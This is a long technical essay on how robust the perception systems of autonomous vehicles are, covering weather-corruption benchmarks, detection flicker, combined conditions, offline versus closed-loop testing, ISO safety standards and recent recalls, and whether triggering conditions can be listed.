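In 2023, camera-only detectors were by far the most fragile, and BEVFormer detected almost nothing in simulated snow. By 2026 the gap seems to have closed. However, RoboDistill had an advantage the 2023 detectors lacked. Its image network started from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose vision network, which Song and colleagues trained further on driving images with every corruption type in the benchmark applied at all five severities. They report that the detector scored 56.8 in simulated rain on the KITTI version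 without this extra training and 86.8 with it. The training added both driving images and corruptions, so the comparison does not separate their effects, but it is hard to treat 86.8 as the score for a condition absent from training.

Michaelis and colleagues asked users of their benchmark not to train on its corruptions, citing Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on one kind of distortion did not help image classifiers with other kinds. If that also holds for driving detectors, the high scores of 2026 are evidence of robustness to weather that the developers simulated in advance, and much weaker evidence of robustness to anything else. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) mainly tests detectors trained only on clean nuScenes data, and compares detectors on known corruptions separately.

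Some conditions remained hard even with the extra training. RoboDistill's KITTI version builds on Focals Conv, one of the detectors Dong and colleagues tested. It raised Focals Conv's score in snow from 34.8 to 85.5, but its score for fast-moving objects only from 49.1 to 53.2, against a clean score of 88.1.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a higher average score, 68.5 over 20 corruption types, for a detector that combines camera and lidar. That is 8.55% below its clean score of 74.9. An earlier detector, RoboFusion, loses almost the same share, 8.58%, so most of MambaFusion's gain under corruption comes from better detection overall. MambaFusion did better than RoboFusion in rain and worse in snow.

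Published comparisons need careful reading for other reasons too. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) compares its new method's results at severity 2 with results for most rival methods averaged over all five severities. Two corruptions, strong sunlight and interference between lidars, account for much of the new method's improvement over its own baseline.

A detector with both cameras and lidar does not always use the better sensor. When Song and colleagues blocked part of the lidar's field of view, the combined detector scored 47.3, the same as the lidar-only version. The cameras still had a full view, and the camera-only version scores 53.3 with undisturbed images, so the combined detector would have scored higher using only the cameras.

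### Small errors of position

The largest losses in the nuScenes tests came from errors in the estimate of the car's own position and heading, which a bystander could not see. A lidar measures its points one after another while the car is moving, so software uses this estimate to shift the points and undo the car's movement. When Dong and colleagues added small random errors to the estimate, BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 27.6 and CenterPoint from 59.3 to 11.0. TransFusion, which like BEVFusion combines cameras and lidar, fell from 66.4 to 9.0.

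FUTR3D, also a combined detector, did best under this corruption, with 31.9, but lost the most when the noise was in the cameras. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to how heavily each detector relies on each sensor. The choice between the two designs therefore partly determines which triggering conditions the car will have.

Errors in the relative position of camera and lidar had less consistent effects. Dong and colleagues simulated these errors, which vibration can cause, by adding random noise to the calibration. BEVFusion's score on nuScenes was practically unchanged at 68.4, but Focals Conv's score on KITTI fell from 85.9 to 43.0. The two detectors merge the sensor data differently, and the two benchmarks also score detections differently. For cars, KITTI requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 70%, whereas nuScenes uses the distance between their centres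 on the ground. A small shift in a predicted box can therefore count as a miss on KITTI but still be correct on nuScenes.

Changes in the pose of other road users mostly did less harm. When Dong and colleagues rotated the objects in nuScenes, BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 65.1 and BEVFormer's from 41.7 to 34.0.

A developer can list all these corruptions by name, and a car can monitor some of them, for instance by comparing two estimates of its own position. But the published scores are averages over five severities, so they measure how much performance a detector loses, not whether the loss is gradual or happens all at once beyond a certain error.

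### Recorded weather

To check whether simulated corruptions predict performance on the road, Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. A detector trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain (a 1% loss) and 23.6 in snow (15%). One trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night (28%). These losses are far smaller than the 67% on the simulated corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues explain that the weather in BDD100k is often mild, and that many "rainy" images show only a wet road.

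The evidence that simulation and reality agree is therefore indirect. Adding the stylised images to the training data raised the score on the simulated corruptions from 12.2 to 17.2, but raised the scores in real rain, snow and darkness by only 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 points. The simulated tests correctly predicted which detector would do better, but not by how much. Michaelis and colleagues also cite Volk and colleagues, who trained a detector on images with synthetic rain and reported better results in real rain.

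Dong and colleagues say they checked that detectors' results in simulated weather were consistent with results in real bad weather. They accept that a gap remains, because a real car can meet bad weather and an unusual object at the same time. They simulated lidar data with physical models of how rain, snow and fog scatter laser light, and camera data with image effects that look realistic to people. As with Hawkins's synthetic rain, effects that look realistic to people may not affect a network as real weather does, so the lidar simulation seems more reliable.

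In simulated snow, Focals Conv kept 40% of its score on KITTI, while BEVFusion kept 92% on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think this is because nuScenes includes rain and other bad weather, so detectors trained on it have learned to deal with such conditions. The looser scoring on nuScenes may also contribute.

The DENSE dataset contains real recordings of dense fog, collected over more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe at visibilities of 20 to 100 metres, plus 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses it alongside the simulated weather of the KITTI benchmark. The densest fog in the simulated Cityscapes images corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, so the table of fog results doesn't cover the conditions in DENSE, and extending its curve to a visibility of 50 metres would be guesswork.

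### Outputs that change for no visible reason

Azulay and Weiss reported in 2018 that shifting an image by a few pixels could change an image classifier's answer, and Engstrom and colleagues found that small rotations and shifts were enough to mislead classifiers. One cause is that many networks discard values as they process an image. Suppose a layer keeps every second value of the row 0, 9, 0, 9. It keeps either two zeros or two nines, depending on where the row starts, so a shift of one pixel can change everything the next layer receives.

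Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, looked for similar behaviour in detectors of people, which are closer to what a car needs. They applied ordinary image changes and two more realistic ones, haze that was heavier on distant objects and blur that matched a lens focused at a particular distance. For the realistic changes, they worked out the distance of each part of the scene from pairs of stereo camera images. In some cases, performance dropped catastrophically after changes that people could barely perceive.

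Their example images show how large the drop can be for one person in one image. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the system find more people, but it also accepts more false detections. Pezzementi and colleagues calculated how many false detections per image the developer would have to accept to keep finding the person. In the images that changed the most, moderate blur or haze raised this number by three to five orders of magnitude.

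Suppose that before the change, the detector could find the person at a setting that produced one false detection in 10,000 images. An increase of three orders of magnitude would mean one false detection in every 10 images, and an increase of five would mean 10 in every image. No driving system could use a detector with so many false detections, so in practice the detector would miss a person whom a human could still see.

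The example images are worst cases, so they do not show how common such drops are. The published drops show that detectors can be extremely sensitive, but not whether a detector fails at one sharp threshold or alternates between finding and losing a person as haze thickens. If it loses the person at a certain amount of haze and never finds them again in thicker haze, a developer could locate the threshold by testing more finely, and haze would be a named condition with an unexpectedly strict limit. No such threshold exists if the detector finds the person again in slightly thicker haze and then loses them once more.

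Neighbouring video frames give a more natural test because the differences between them are not added artificially. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues collected sets of frames from everyday videos and had people check that the frames in each set looked alike. They counted a network as correct only if it was right on every frame in the set. For image classifiers, accuracy fell by a median of 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on another, compared with testing a single frame from each set. For three object detectors, mean average precision fell by a median of 14 points. The measure is strict, but it captures errors that ordinary test scores can miss.

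Researchers can also count the changes directly. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip rate is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the output changes:

flip rate = 1/(m(n−1)) × Σ_i Σ_(j=2…n) [ f(x_(i,j)) ≠ f(x_(i,j−1)) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the network's output f differs between frame j and the frame before it in sequence i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 10 frames. A detector that misses her in frames 3, 7 and 8 changes its output four times across the nine pairs of consecutive frames, a flip rate of 44%. A detector that misses her only in the first three frames changes its output once, a flip rate of 11%. Both find her in 70% of the frames. A high flip rate indicates erratic behaviour but not necessarily danger, since one long miss can be more dangerous than several short ones.

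Average scores on corrupted images can also hide such changes, as with the stop signs in haze. A detector that finds 20 fewer pedestrians in slight haze may have lost 120 that it found in the clean images and gained 100 that it had missed. Researchers could report which objects were lost and gained with almost no extra work, since they have already run the network on both sets of images.

There seem to be few measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often driving detectors flip, and the nearest recent figures come from drones. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports the percentage of pixels whose label changed between consecutive sampled frames, which was 29%, 25% and 16% for the three systems it covers. Much of this could be due to the drone's movement, because a pixel that showed a roof in one frame may show a street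 in the next. To account for this, the study used depth measurements to match the same points on the ground for the system with the lowest rate. Averaged over five scenes, its rate fell only from 30% to 26%. Matching errors may account for some of the remaining changes, but probably not all.

Developers of video systems treat the problem as routine. *COVTrack++* (2026), a paper on tracking objects through video, describes detections that flicker between nearly identical frames and attributes this to confidence scores drifting across the detection threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.50 and an object scores 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 in three consecutive frames, it disappears in the second. This is a milder fault than the one Pezzementi and colleagues found, because the score barely changes here, whereas in their case it collapsed.

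Software that tracks objects over time can repair such gaps or widen them. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, includes a rule for "detector flicker" that keeps a recently well-detected object at its predicted position for up to two missed frames. Without this rule, the tracking software may delete an object after one missed frame and wait for several new detections before reporting it again, which lengthens a one-frame gap to several frames. Such repairs help with brief flicker, but not with a person whom the detector misses throughout.

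### Conditions that act together

Standard benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, but in practice corruptions often have a common cause. In low light, a camera may use a longer exposure, which causes motion blur, a wider aperture, which narrows the range of distances in focus, and a more sensitive setting, which adds noise. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, tested whether results for single corruptions also hold for such mixtures. They simulated ten camera environments, each with five corruptions whose strengths influenced one another through randomly chosen causal links. In each environment, they measured how much accuracy an image classifier lost when they raised one corruption from absent to mild and let the others vary according to the links.

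The table shows the loss in percentage points for ResNet50, an older but still common network. The last column covers the three environments with figures in the main results.

| Corruption | Loss when applied alone | Loss when applied with others |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 7.0, 12.4 |
| Shot noise | 19.0 | 3.6, 13.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.7 | 5.9, 4.1 |
| Pixelation | 12.8 | 5.3, 3.9 |
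| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | 7.0, 4.8, 4.7 |

Every corruption reduced accuracy less when added to a mixture than when applied alone, because the other corruptions had usually lowered accuracy already. The relative importance of the corruptions also changed. Shot noise alone reduced accuracy more than Gaussian noise did, but in the first environment it reduced accuracy less than Gaussian blur did. A developer who used tests of single corruptions to decide which weakness to fix first could choose badly.

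Drenkow and colleagues also propose a method to estimate these effects from ordinary images, without changing the conditions one by one. The developer draws a diagram of which imaging factors influence which, and a statistical model separates their effects on accuracy. The estimates were wrong by less than one percentage point on average, and a few mistaken arrows in the diagram made little difference. The method needs a record of the conditions for each image, such as exposure time. Public datasets rarely include this, so the tests used simulated data, but a carmaker could record it for its own fleet. The tests covered object recognition and other general vision tasks, not driving.

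Dong and colleagues added noise to the camera and lidar data of Focals Conv, a detector for driving, at the same time. Its accuracy fell below that of lidar-only detectors, which camera noise can't affect. The camera, normally a safeguard, had become another source of error.

### What the scores leave out

Corruption benchmarks give every condition the same weight, however rare it is. In the average for BEVFormer, snow counts as much as rain, and clear weather is left out. If a car drove 90% of the time in clear weather, 7% in rain, 2% in fog and 1% in snow, weighting the published scores by those shares would give roughly 40, or 96% of the clean score, compared with 55% in the benchmark. This is only an estimate, because average precision doesn't combine exactly like this. The weighted figure is closer to what the car's owner would experience over a year. The equal average is more useful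 to a developer looking for weaknesses, and the separate score for snow is better still, since a score of 5.7 means that the car can't rely on that detector in snow. The developer has to get the probability of meeting each condition from traffic and weather data.

The scores also do not reflect whether a missed object mattered. A parked car on the far side of a junction counts as much as one directly ahead. Dong and colleagues' main KITTI results cover only cars at moderate difficulty, with pedestrians and cyclists in an appendix. Average precision can fall because a network misses objects, detects objects that do not exist or, particularly on KITTI, slightly misplaces the boxes around real objects. The tests of whole vehicles show that these errors have different consequences for braking.

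The benchmarks score each image or lidar scan separately. As with Hawkins's requirement for 95% of frames, missing one pedestrian for a long time can therefore count the same as missing many pedestrians briefly.

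## Do these perception errors make the vehicle behave dangerously?

A car can usually drive through a perception error in a single frame. Software that tracks objects over time, a second type of sensor, the planner's safety margin and, as a last resort, emergency braking each give it a chance to recover. Errors become dangerous when they outlast these protections or defeat several at once, and bad weather can cause both. Researchers have tested whole driving systems in simulation, but their results differ on how well a network's scores on recorded images predict how it will drive.

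### From a wrong frame to a late stop

Tracking software links detections in successive frames into a track, which records one object's position and speed. It bridges short gaps in detection and can filter out brief false detections by holding back a new track until several frames confirm it. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car whose planner, which chooses the car's path, receives only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. If a detector reports a nonexistent object at the same spot in a random 1 frame in 100, the chance that it does so in four given frames is 1 in 100 million. The rule also delays the response to real objects. At 20 lidar scans per second, a car at 30 miles per hour travels two metres in the 0.15 seconds between the first scan and the fourth.

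The figure of 1 in 100 million assumes that each frame fails independently of the last. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame in 10, and the tracker drops her after five misses in a row. If failures are independent, the chance of missing her in five given frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. An approach of 53 frames, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example, has 49 places where such a run could begin, so the chance rises to about 1 in 2,300. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever caused a miss in one frame is probably still there in the next. Suppose the detector still misses 10% of frames overall. If a miss repeats in the next frame 90% of the time, the chance for five given frames is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 1 in 15. If the failure lasts as long as the scene stays the same, the chance is close to 1 in 10.

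A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose the car accepts an object when either its camera or its radar reports it, so that it overlooks the object only when both miss it. If each sensor misses with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss together), then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The table shows the chance of overlooking the pedestrian in five given frames when each sensor misses her in 1 frame in 10.

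| Sensors | Each frame fails independently | A failure lasts for all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Two sensors, independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.5 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 18 |
| Two sensors that always miss together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Even a small correlation between sensor failures matters when failures are rare. In the earlier example, rain made joint failures of camera and radar ten times as common as a fault tree would predict, yet the correlation was only about 0.09. Designers could instead require both sensors to confirm an object, which would prevent many false brakings. But the car would then miss the pedestrian in 19 frames out of 100 instead of 1, if the sensors fail independently.

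The planner's margin is the distance the car has left after allowing for the distance it needs to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles per hour and with a one-second reaction, a car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Suppose the detector can first see a stop sign at 80 metres. On the dry road, the car could miss the sign for the next four seconds and still stop in time. On the wet road, it could miss it for only about two.

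Vassilev and colleagues ran five object detectors on scenes with a stop sign, mostly simulated, and found that fog and low sun reduced performance most. Performance also fell with distance and when bad weather coincided with partly hidden objects. Wet weather can therefore shorten the distance at which the car detects the sign and lengthen its stopping distance. If fog cut the detection range to 40 metres, the car would stop in time on dry asphalt but not on wet. A developer who multiplied separate estimates of the chance of a late detection and the chance of a slippery road would understate the risk.

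Automated emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent, and it brakes harder than a planner normally would. The braking term in Vassilev and colleagues' formula is almost exactly the distance a car needs when it uses all the available grip, although they describe the stop as comfortable. A car that starts braking at that distance therefore can't stop sooner by braking harder. If the planner instead brakes at a gentler 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 43 metres on the dry road, and emergency braking could shorten that by up to 18 metres. This works only if the emergency system detects the obstacle, and a system that uses the same camera and network as the planner will probably miss the same pedestrian.

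### Rain that defeats the tracker

Tracking can also spread an error, because the tracker uses each detection to estimate where an object is heading. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) looked for sequences of small disturbances that would mislead a lidar system in this way. The system combined a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where each vehicle will go next. They ran it on 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and added rain with a physical model that removes lidar points, makes distances less accurate and adds reflections from drops.

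A search program tried up to 2,000 sequences of disturbances per scene and kept the most probable one that caused a failure. A failure meant the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than two metres, or all five of the system's most confident predictions for a vehicle ended more than 15 metres from where it really went. Delecki and colleagues did not count errors the system already made without rain.

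| Test | Rain, mm per hour | Scenes with a failure, guided search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | 20–40 | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Tracking or prediction | 5–15 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Prediction only | 5–15 | 29.3% | 21.9% |

When both tracking and prediction failures counted, the searches found only tracking failures. The rain led to poor detections, and the tracker lost or misplaced the vehicle before a wrong prediction could develop. In one scene from the rain tests, the system's own car was waiting at a traffic light while the car to its left accelerated straight ahead. With the added rain, the system predicted that the other car would turn right across its path, which could have led to unnecessary hard braking.

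In a simpler test on a single vehicle, the search removed only 15 lidar points from the front of a turning car in one scan, and none in the scans before it. The detector then turned the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An existing attack method that looks for the most influential points in each scan removed 112 points in total, and the detector never found the car.

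The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which a determined search found at least one failure, not the chance that the system fails in rain. In about three-quarters of the scenes, a random search of the same size found no failure in heavy rain. If each attempt was a separate run through the scene, the chance of failure per run in such a scene is below about 0.15%, by the same calculation as for test driving. That is reassuring, but the simulation treats the disturbance as independent from scan to scan. Water on a real sensor's cover would persist between scans, and the effect of persistence on the chance of five misses in a row suggests that this could matter a great deal. No vehicle drove in the experiment, so it shows wrong tracks and predictions but not wrong manoeuvres.

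### Recorded images or whole drives

Offline testing, which runs a network on recorded data, is quick, but the network's output doesn't affect the next image. In online or closed-loop testing, the network drives a real or simulated car, so its errors change the images it receives next. Offline tests would be enough if they reliably predicted online results.

The most favourable evidence for a link between offline detection scores and driving comes from Schreier and colleagues, who put 16 lidar detectors in turn into the same simulated car and had each drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic. Average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 (ignoring the sign, since better detectors have fewer collisions).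 The nuScenes detection score had slightly higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.91. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96.

They also measured how far the planner's path moves when it receives the detector's output instead of the true positions. This predicted collisions less well, with a correlation of 0.77, even though it ought to be closer to driving. They conclude that offline scores are good enough for rough comparisons, which is useful because an offline score takes about four minutes to compute and a full set of drives takes three days.

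The result applies to comparisons between detectors, each averaged over all 36 routes, so it does not show that a good score rules out a collision on a particular route. Half of the 16 detectors were versions saved halfway through training, which probably widened the range of quality and so made a high correlation easier to obtain. The car also received its lane and the traffic-light states directly from the simulator, and the tests used only one planner.

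Offline tests did much worse when researchers used them to judge whether a network passed or failed each scenario. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three networks that steer directly from camera images. They generated 90 simulated scenarios that together included every pair of values for 32 features, such as road type, weather and speed. A network passed offline if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

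| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios, and the offline test was more lenient in all but two of those cases. In those two, the car stayed in its lane only because the road was short. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate. In one scenario the steering error never reached one degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. They derived the 2.5-degree limit by treating it as an error in direction, which would take a car at 30 kilometres per hour one metre off course in 2.7 seconds. By the same geometry, a constant error of one degree would take the car one metre off course in about seven seconds. Errors that alternate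 between left and right largely cancel out, but the offline average ignores their direction.

Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which a developer could rely on the offline result and skip the simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule for predicting when offline and online results would agree was right only 71% of the time. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the results disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. A developer who changed the network therefore could not reuse the old list of conditions that were safe to test offline.

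Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, replicated an earlier version of this work and reached the opposite conclusion. They had two main objections to the original study. First, it took the correct steering angles from an autopilot that drove the same road along a different path, so the angles did not correspond to the images the network saw near a failure. Second, it averaged the error over the whole drive, so a long stretch of good steering could hide a few bad seconds. Stocco and colleagues instead measured the error only in the frames just before the car left the road, and took the correct angle from the most similar training image. With these changes, large offline errors and driving failures mostly occurred together, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

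Both findings can be true. The replication shows that the errors leading to a failure are usually visible in the images, but the researchers knew where to look because the car had already failed. A developer with only recorded images does not know which few seconds matter, and the recordings may not include the views from a car that has begun to drift. The replication is a good argument for scoring short windows instead of whole drives, but a weaker one for giving up closed-loop tests.

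Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied 32 kinds of image change to two systems, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and a network that steers and accelerates a simulated car. They tested the labelling network on computer-generated street images and scored the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. They tested the driving network in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 drives per change in each, covering ten roads at five strengths of the change. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road without leaving it or running out of time.

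| Change to the image | Overlap, pixel labelling | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Shifting the image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Snow barely affected the pixel labels in the offline test, but the car in the Udacity simulator left the road on 35 of 50 drives in snow. Impulse noise did the most damage to the labels and hardly affected the driving. The two tests used different networks for different tasks, so unlike the work of Ul Haq and colleagues, they do not measure the gap between offline and online testing. They do show that a developer cannot reuse one network's list of harmful conditions for another network, even in the same car.

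Results also differed between the two simulators. A change in contrast stopped the car on about half of its drives in Donkey Car but only a tenth in Udacity, while sharpening had the reverse pattern. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the generally higher failure rate in Udacity to its simulation of wheel friction to move the car, whereas Donkey Car moves the car directly according to its inputs. They also trained the steering network separately for each simulator, which may account for part of the difference. Closed-loop testing gives more direct evidence of whether the car behaves dangerously, but a condition that causes a crash in one simulator is still only a potential triggering condition for the real car.

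### A component with a low safety rating

Developers often use the safety rating of each part of a system under ISO 26262 to decide which parts need such tests. The rating depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The levels run from A to D, and anything below A is labelled QM, for "quality management", meaning that ordinary quality control is enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that a QM component can still cause the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

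Their example is a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception component decides whether the car is on such a road. If it wrongly decides that it is, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car needs a human to steer. Because the driver remains responsible, the analysis under ISO 26262 rates the unintended activation as QM. The analysis under ISO 21448 gives the same hazard a severity of 2 (severe injuries, with survival probable) and a controllability of 2 (normally controllable), so the developer has to evaluate the residual risk. A cause tree traces the hazard to a hidden weakness in what the network learned.

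In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, this severity and controllability lead to QM only if the situation has a low or very low probability. At a medium probability, the rating would be A. The QM rating can therefore depend on an estimate of how often drivers meet the situation, which may change when the function is used on new roads. The paper is an analysis without measurements, and it assumes that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion to show what would follow. Its argument still supports the narrower claim that a QM rating means faults in a component need no special treatment, but does not mean that the component's errors without a fault are harmless.

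The example also concerns an unusual kind of error. The network is wrong about whether the car is within its operational design domain, which can happen without missing a pedestrian or losing track of an object. A mistake about the type of road can last for the whole length of that road.

### Failures on public roads

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The agency set out to examine whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars and followed four reported crashes in which a car using the software had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or another condition reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. A preliminary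 evaluation does not establish that the cars have a defect, and without the distance driven, the four crashes do not give a crash rate.

Any reasonable list of triggering conditions would include glare, fog and dust. JAMA's physical method covers all three as stray or scattered light, and anyone working from the American crash codes would have listed at least fog. If the software was at fault in these crashes, a longer list would not have helped, because the car needed to detect that its cameras could no longer see far enough and then slow down or hand over control in time.

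In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024, partly because some of the cars had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would have avoided, and it closed the investigation in July 2025. The recall had nothing to do with weather. A list of objects to test could easily include a chain across an entrance, but a list of weather and lighting conditions would not.

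An earlier Waymo recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in a situation that few lists of triggering conditions would have included. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. The two cars ran the same software and met the same scene, so the second collision was not independent of the first.

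## Does erratic failure show that triggering conditions cannot be listed?

After someone sees a tow truck pull a pickup backwards across two lanes, a developer can add that situation to a list of triggering conditions. An erratic failure is harder to list. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one camera frame but misses her in the next, and nobody can see a difference between the frames, it is unclear what condition the developer should add.

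Erratic failure rules out a list that predicts each individual failure, but engineers can still list conditions that make failures more common, which is closer to what ISO 21448 requires. The list is useful only if the failure rate under each condition stays roughly the same, and there is little evidence on whether it does.

### The argument step by step

1. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario, and developers describe scenarios by things such as weather, road layout and other road users.
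2. Some perception failures depend on image details that no such description contains, such as where the edge of a coat falls on the sensor's grid of pixels.
3. Two drives can therefore fit the same description, and the car can detect a pedestrian on one and miss her on the other.
4. So a list of scenario conditions cannot predict those failures, however long it is.

Step 1 is true of the descriptions developers write, but not of a scenario as ISO defines it. A scene in ISO's sense includes everything present and how those things relate to each other, which would cover the camera's position to the millimetre. ISO adds that such an all-encompassing scene can exist only in simulation, and that a real car perceives an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection" of it. So the decisive detail may be part of the scenario even though no developer could have written it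 down beforehand.

The evidence supports step 2 for image classifiers, which can change their answer when an image shifts by a few pixels, and for some of the person detectors that Pezzementi and colleagues tested. Little has been measured about how often this happens in the detectors of current cars. Step 3 also requires the failure to last or spread, because tracking software can bridge a missed frame and leave the two drives the same. Delecki and colleagues showed that an error in a single lidar scan can spread into a badly wrong prediction, but their experiment did not involve driving a vehicle.

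Step 4 follows if "predict" means saying which approach to a pedestrian will fail, but not if it means saying how many in a thousand will.

### Three things a list could be

A developer who sets out to list the triggering conditions could be trying to write down any of the following:

- every kind of condition that can disturb perception, such as fog, glare or vibration;
- every combination of those conditions, such as light fog with low sun on a wet road;
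- conditions so precise that the car always fails when they are present and never fails when they are absent.

Erratic failure does little to undermine a catalogue that lists kinds of triggering conditions. A shift of one pixel usually comes from movement of the car or the object, and any catalogue would include movement. The lists based on physics may even be close to complete for the signal that leaves the sensor, but we cannot tell from them which images the network will get wrong.

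People may be unable to identify the triggering condition when they examine a failure. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) reports a lidar experiment that also appears in Adee's thesis. A statistical test picked out 62 scenes in which the pattern of missed vehicles did not fit the factors already in the model. Experts examined these scenes and suggested a new condition for 33 of them, but found none for the other 29.

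The 29 scenes are not a count of erratic failures, because the test is bound to flag some scenes by chance and, as Adee and colleagues say, the experts' failure to name a condition does not prove that none was present. Some of the 33 suggestions are also unsound, so people can evidently find a plausible explanation for a failure that has some other cause. In 11 scenes the experts thought it mattered whether vehicles were parked, stopped or moving, but adding this factor to the model increased the number of unexplained scenes by 29%, and Adee and colleagues rejected it. Adding traffic density, which the experts named in 20 scenes, reduced the number by about 25%.

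Many failures do follow patterns that people can name. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a workflow in which general-purpose AI models label the content of images and a search program looks for groups of images on which a network does badly. The tests include street scenes from Cityscapes and BDD100k. The workflow accounts for errors in the labels, but people choose the dimensions in advance, so it cannot find a weakness that none of the dimensions describes.

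### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer describes driving conditions by ten factors, such as fog density and the height of the sun, with four levels each. There are then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer testing one image of each per second would finish in about 12 days, which is feasible. But the developer would need a realistic image of every combination, and one image is not enough to estimate how often the network fails under that combination.

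Ten is also a small number of factors. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) expect a developer to reach 50 categories easily. With only two values per category, full coverage needs 2⁵⁰ tests, which would take about 36 million years at one per second. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch also consider full coverage infeasible for pedestrian detection, where clothing, size, time of day, type of junction, background and weather all vary.

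Pairwise testing makes the task manageable. The developer chooses tests so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV (2019)*, a guide to a simulation tool, has an example with four starting speeds for the car, and three starting positions and four walking speeds for a pedestrian. These make 48 combinations, but 16 tests cover every pair of levels. Fewer would not be enough, because the two four-level factors have 16 pairs between them and each test covers only one.

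For ten four-level factors, the calculation gives these figures.

| What the tests must cover | Groups of factors | Combinations of levels to cover | Lower limit on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 720 | 16 |
| Every triple | 120 | 7,680 | 64 |
| Every group of four | 210 | 53,760 | 256 |
| All ten together | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

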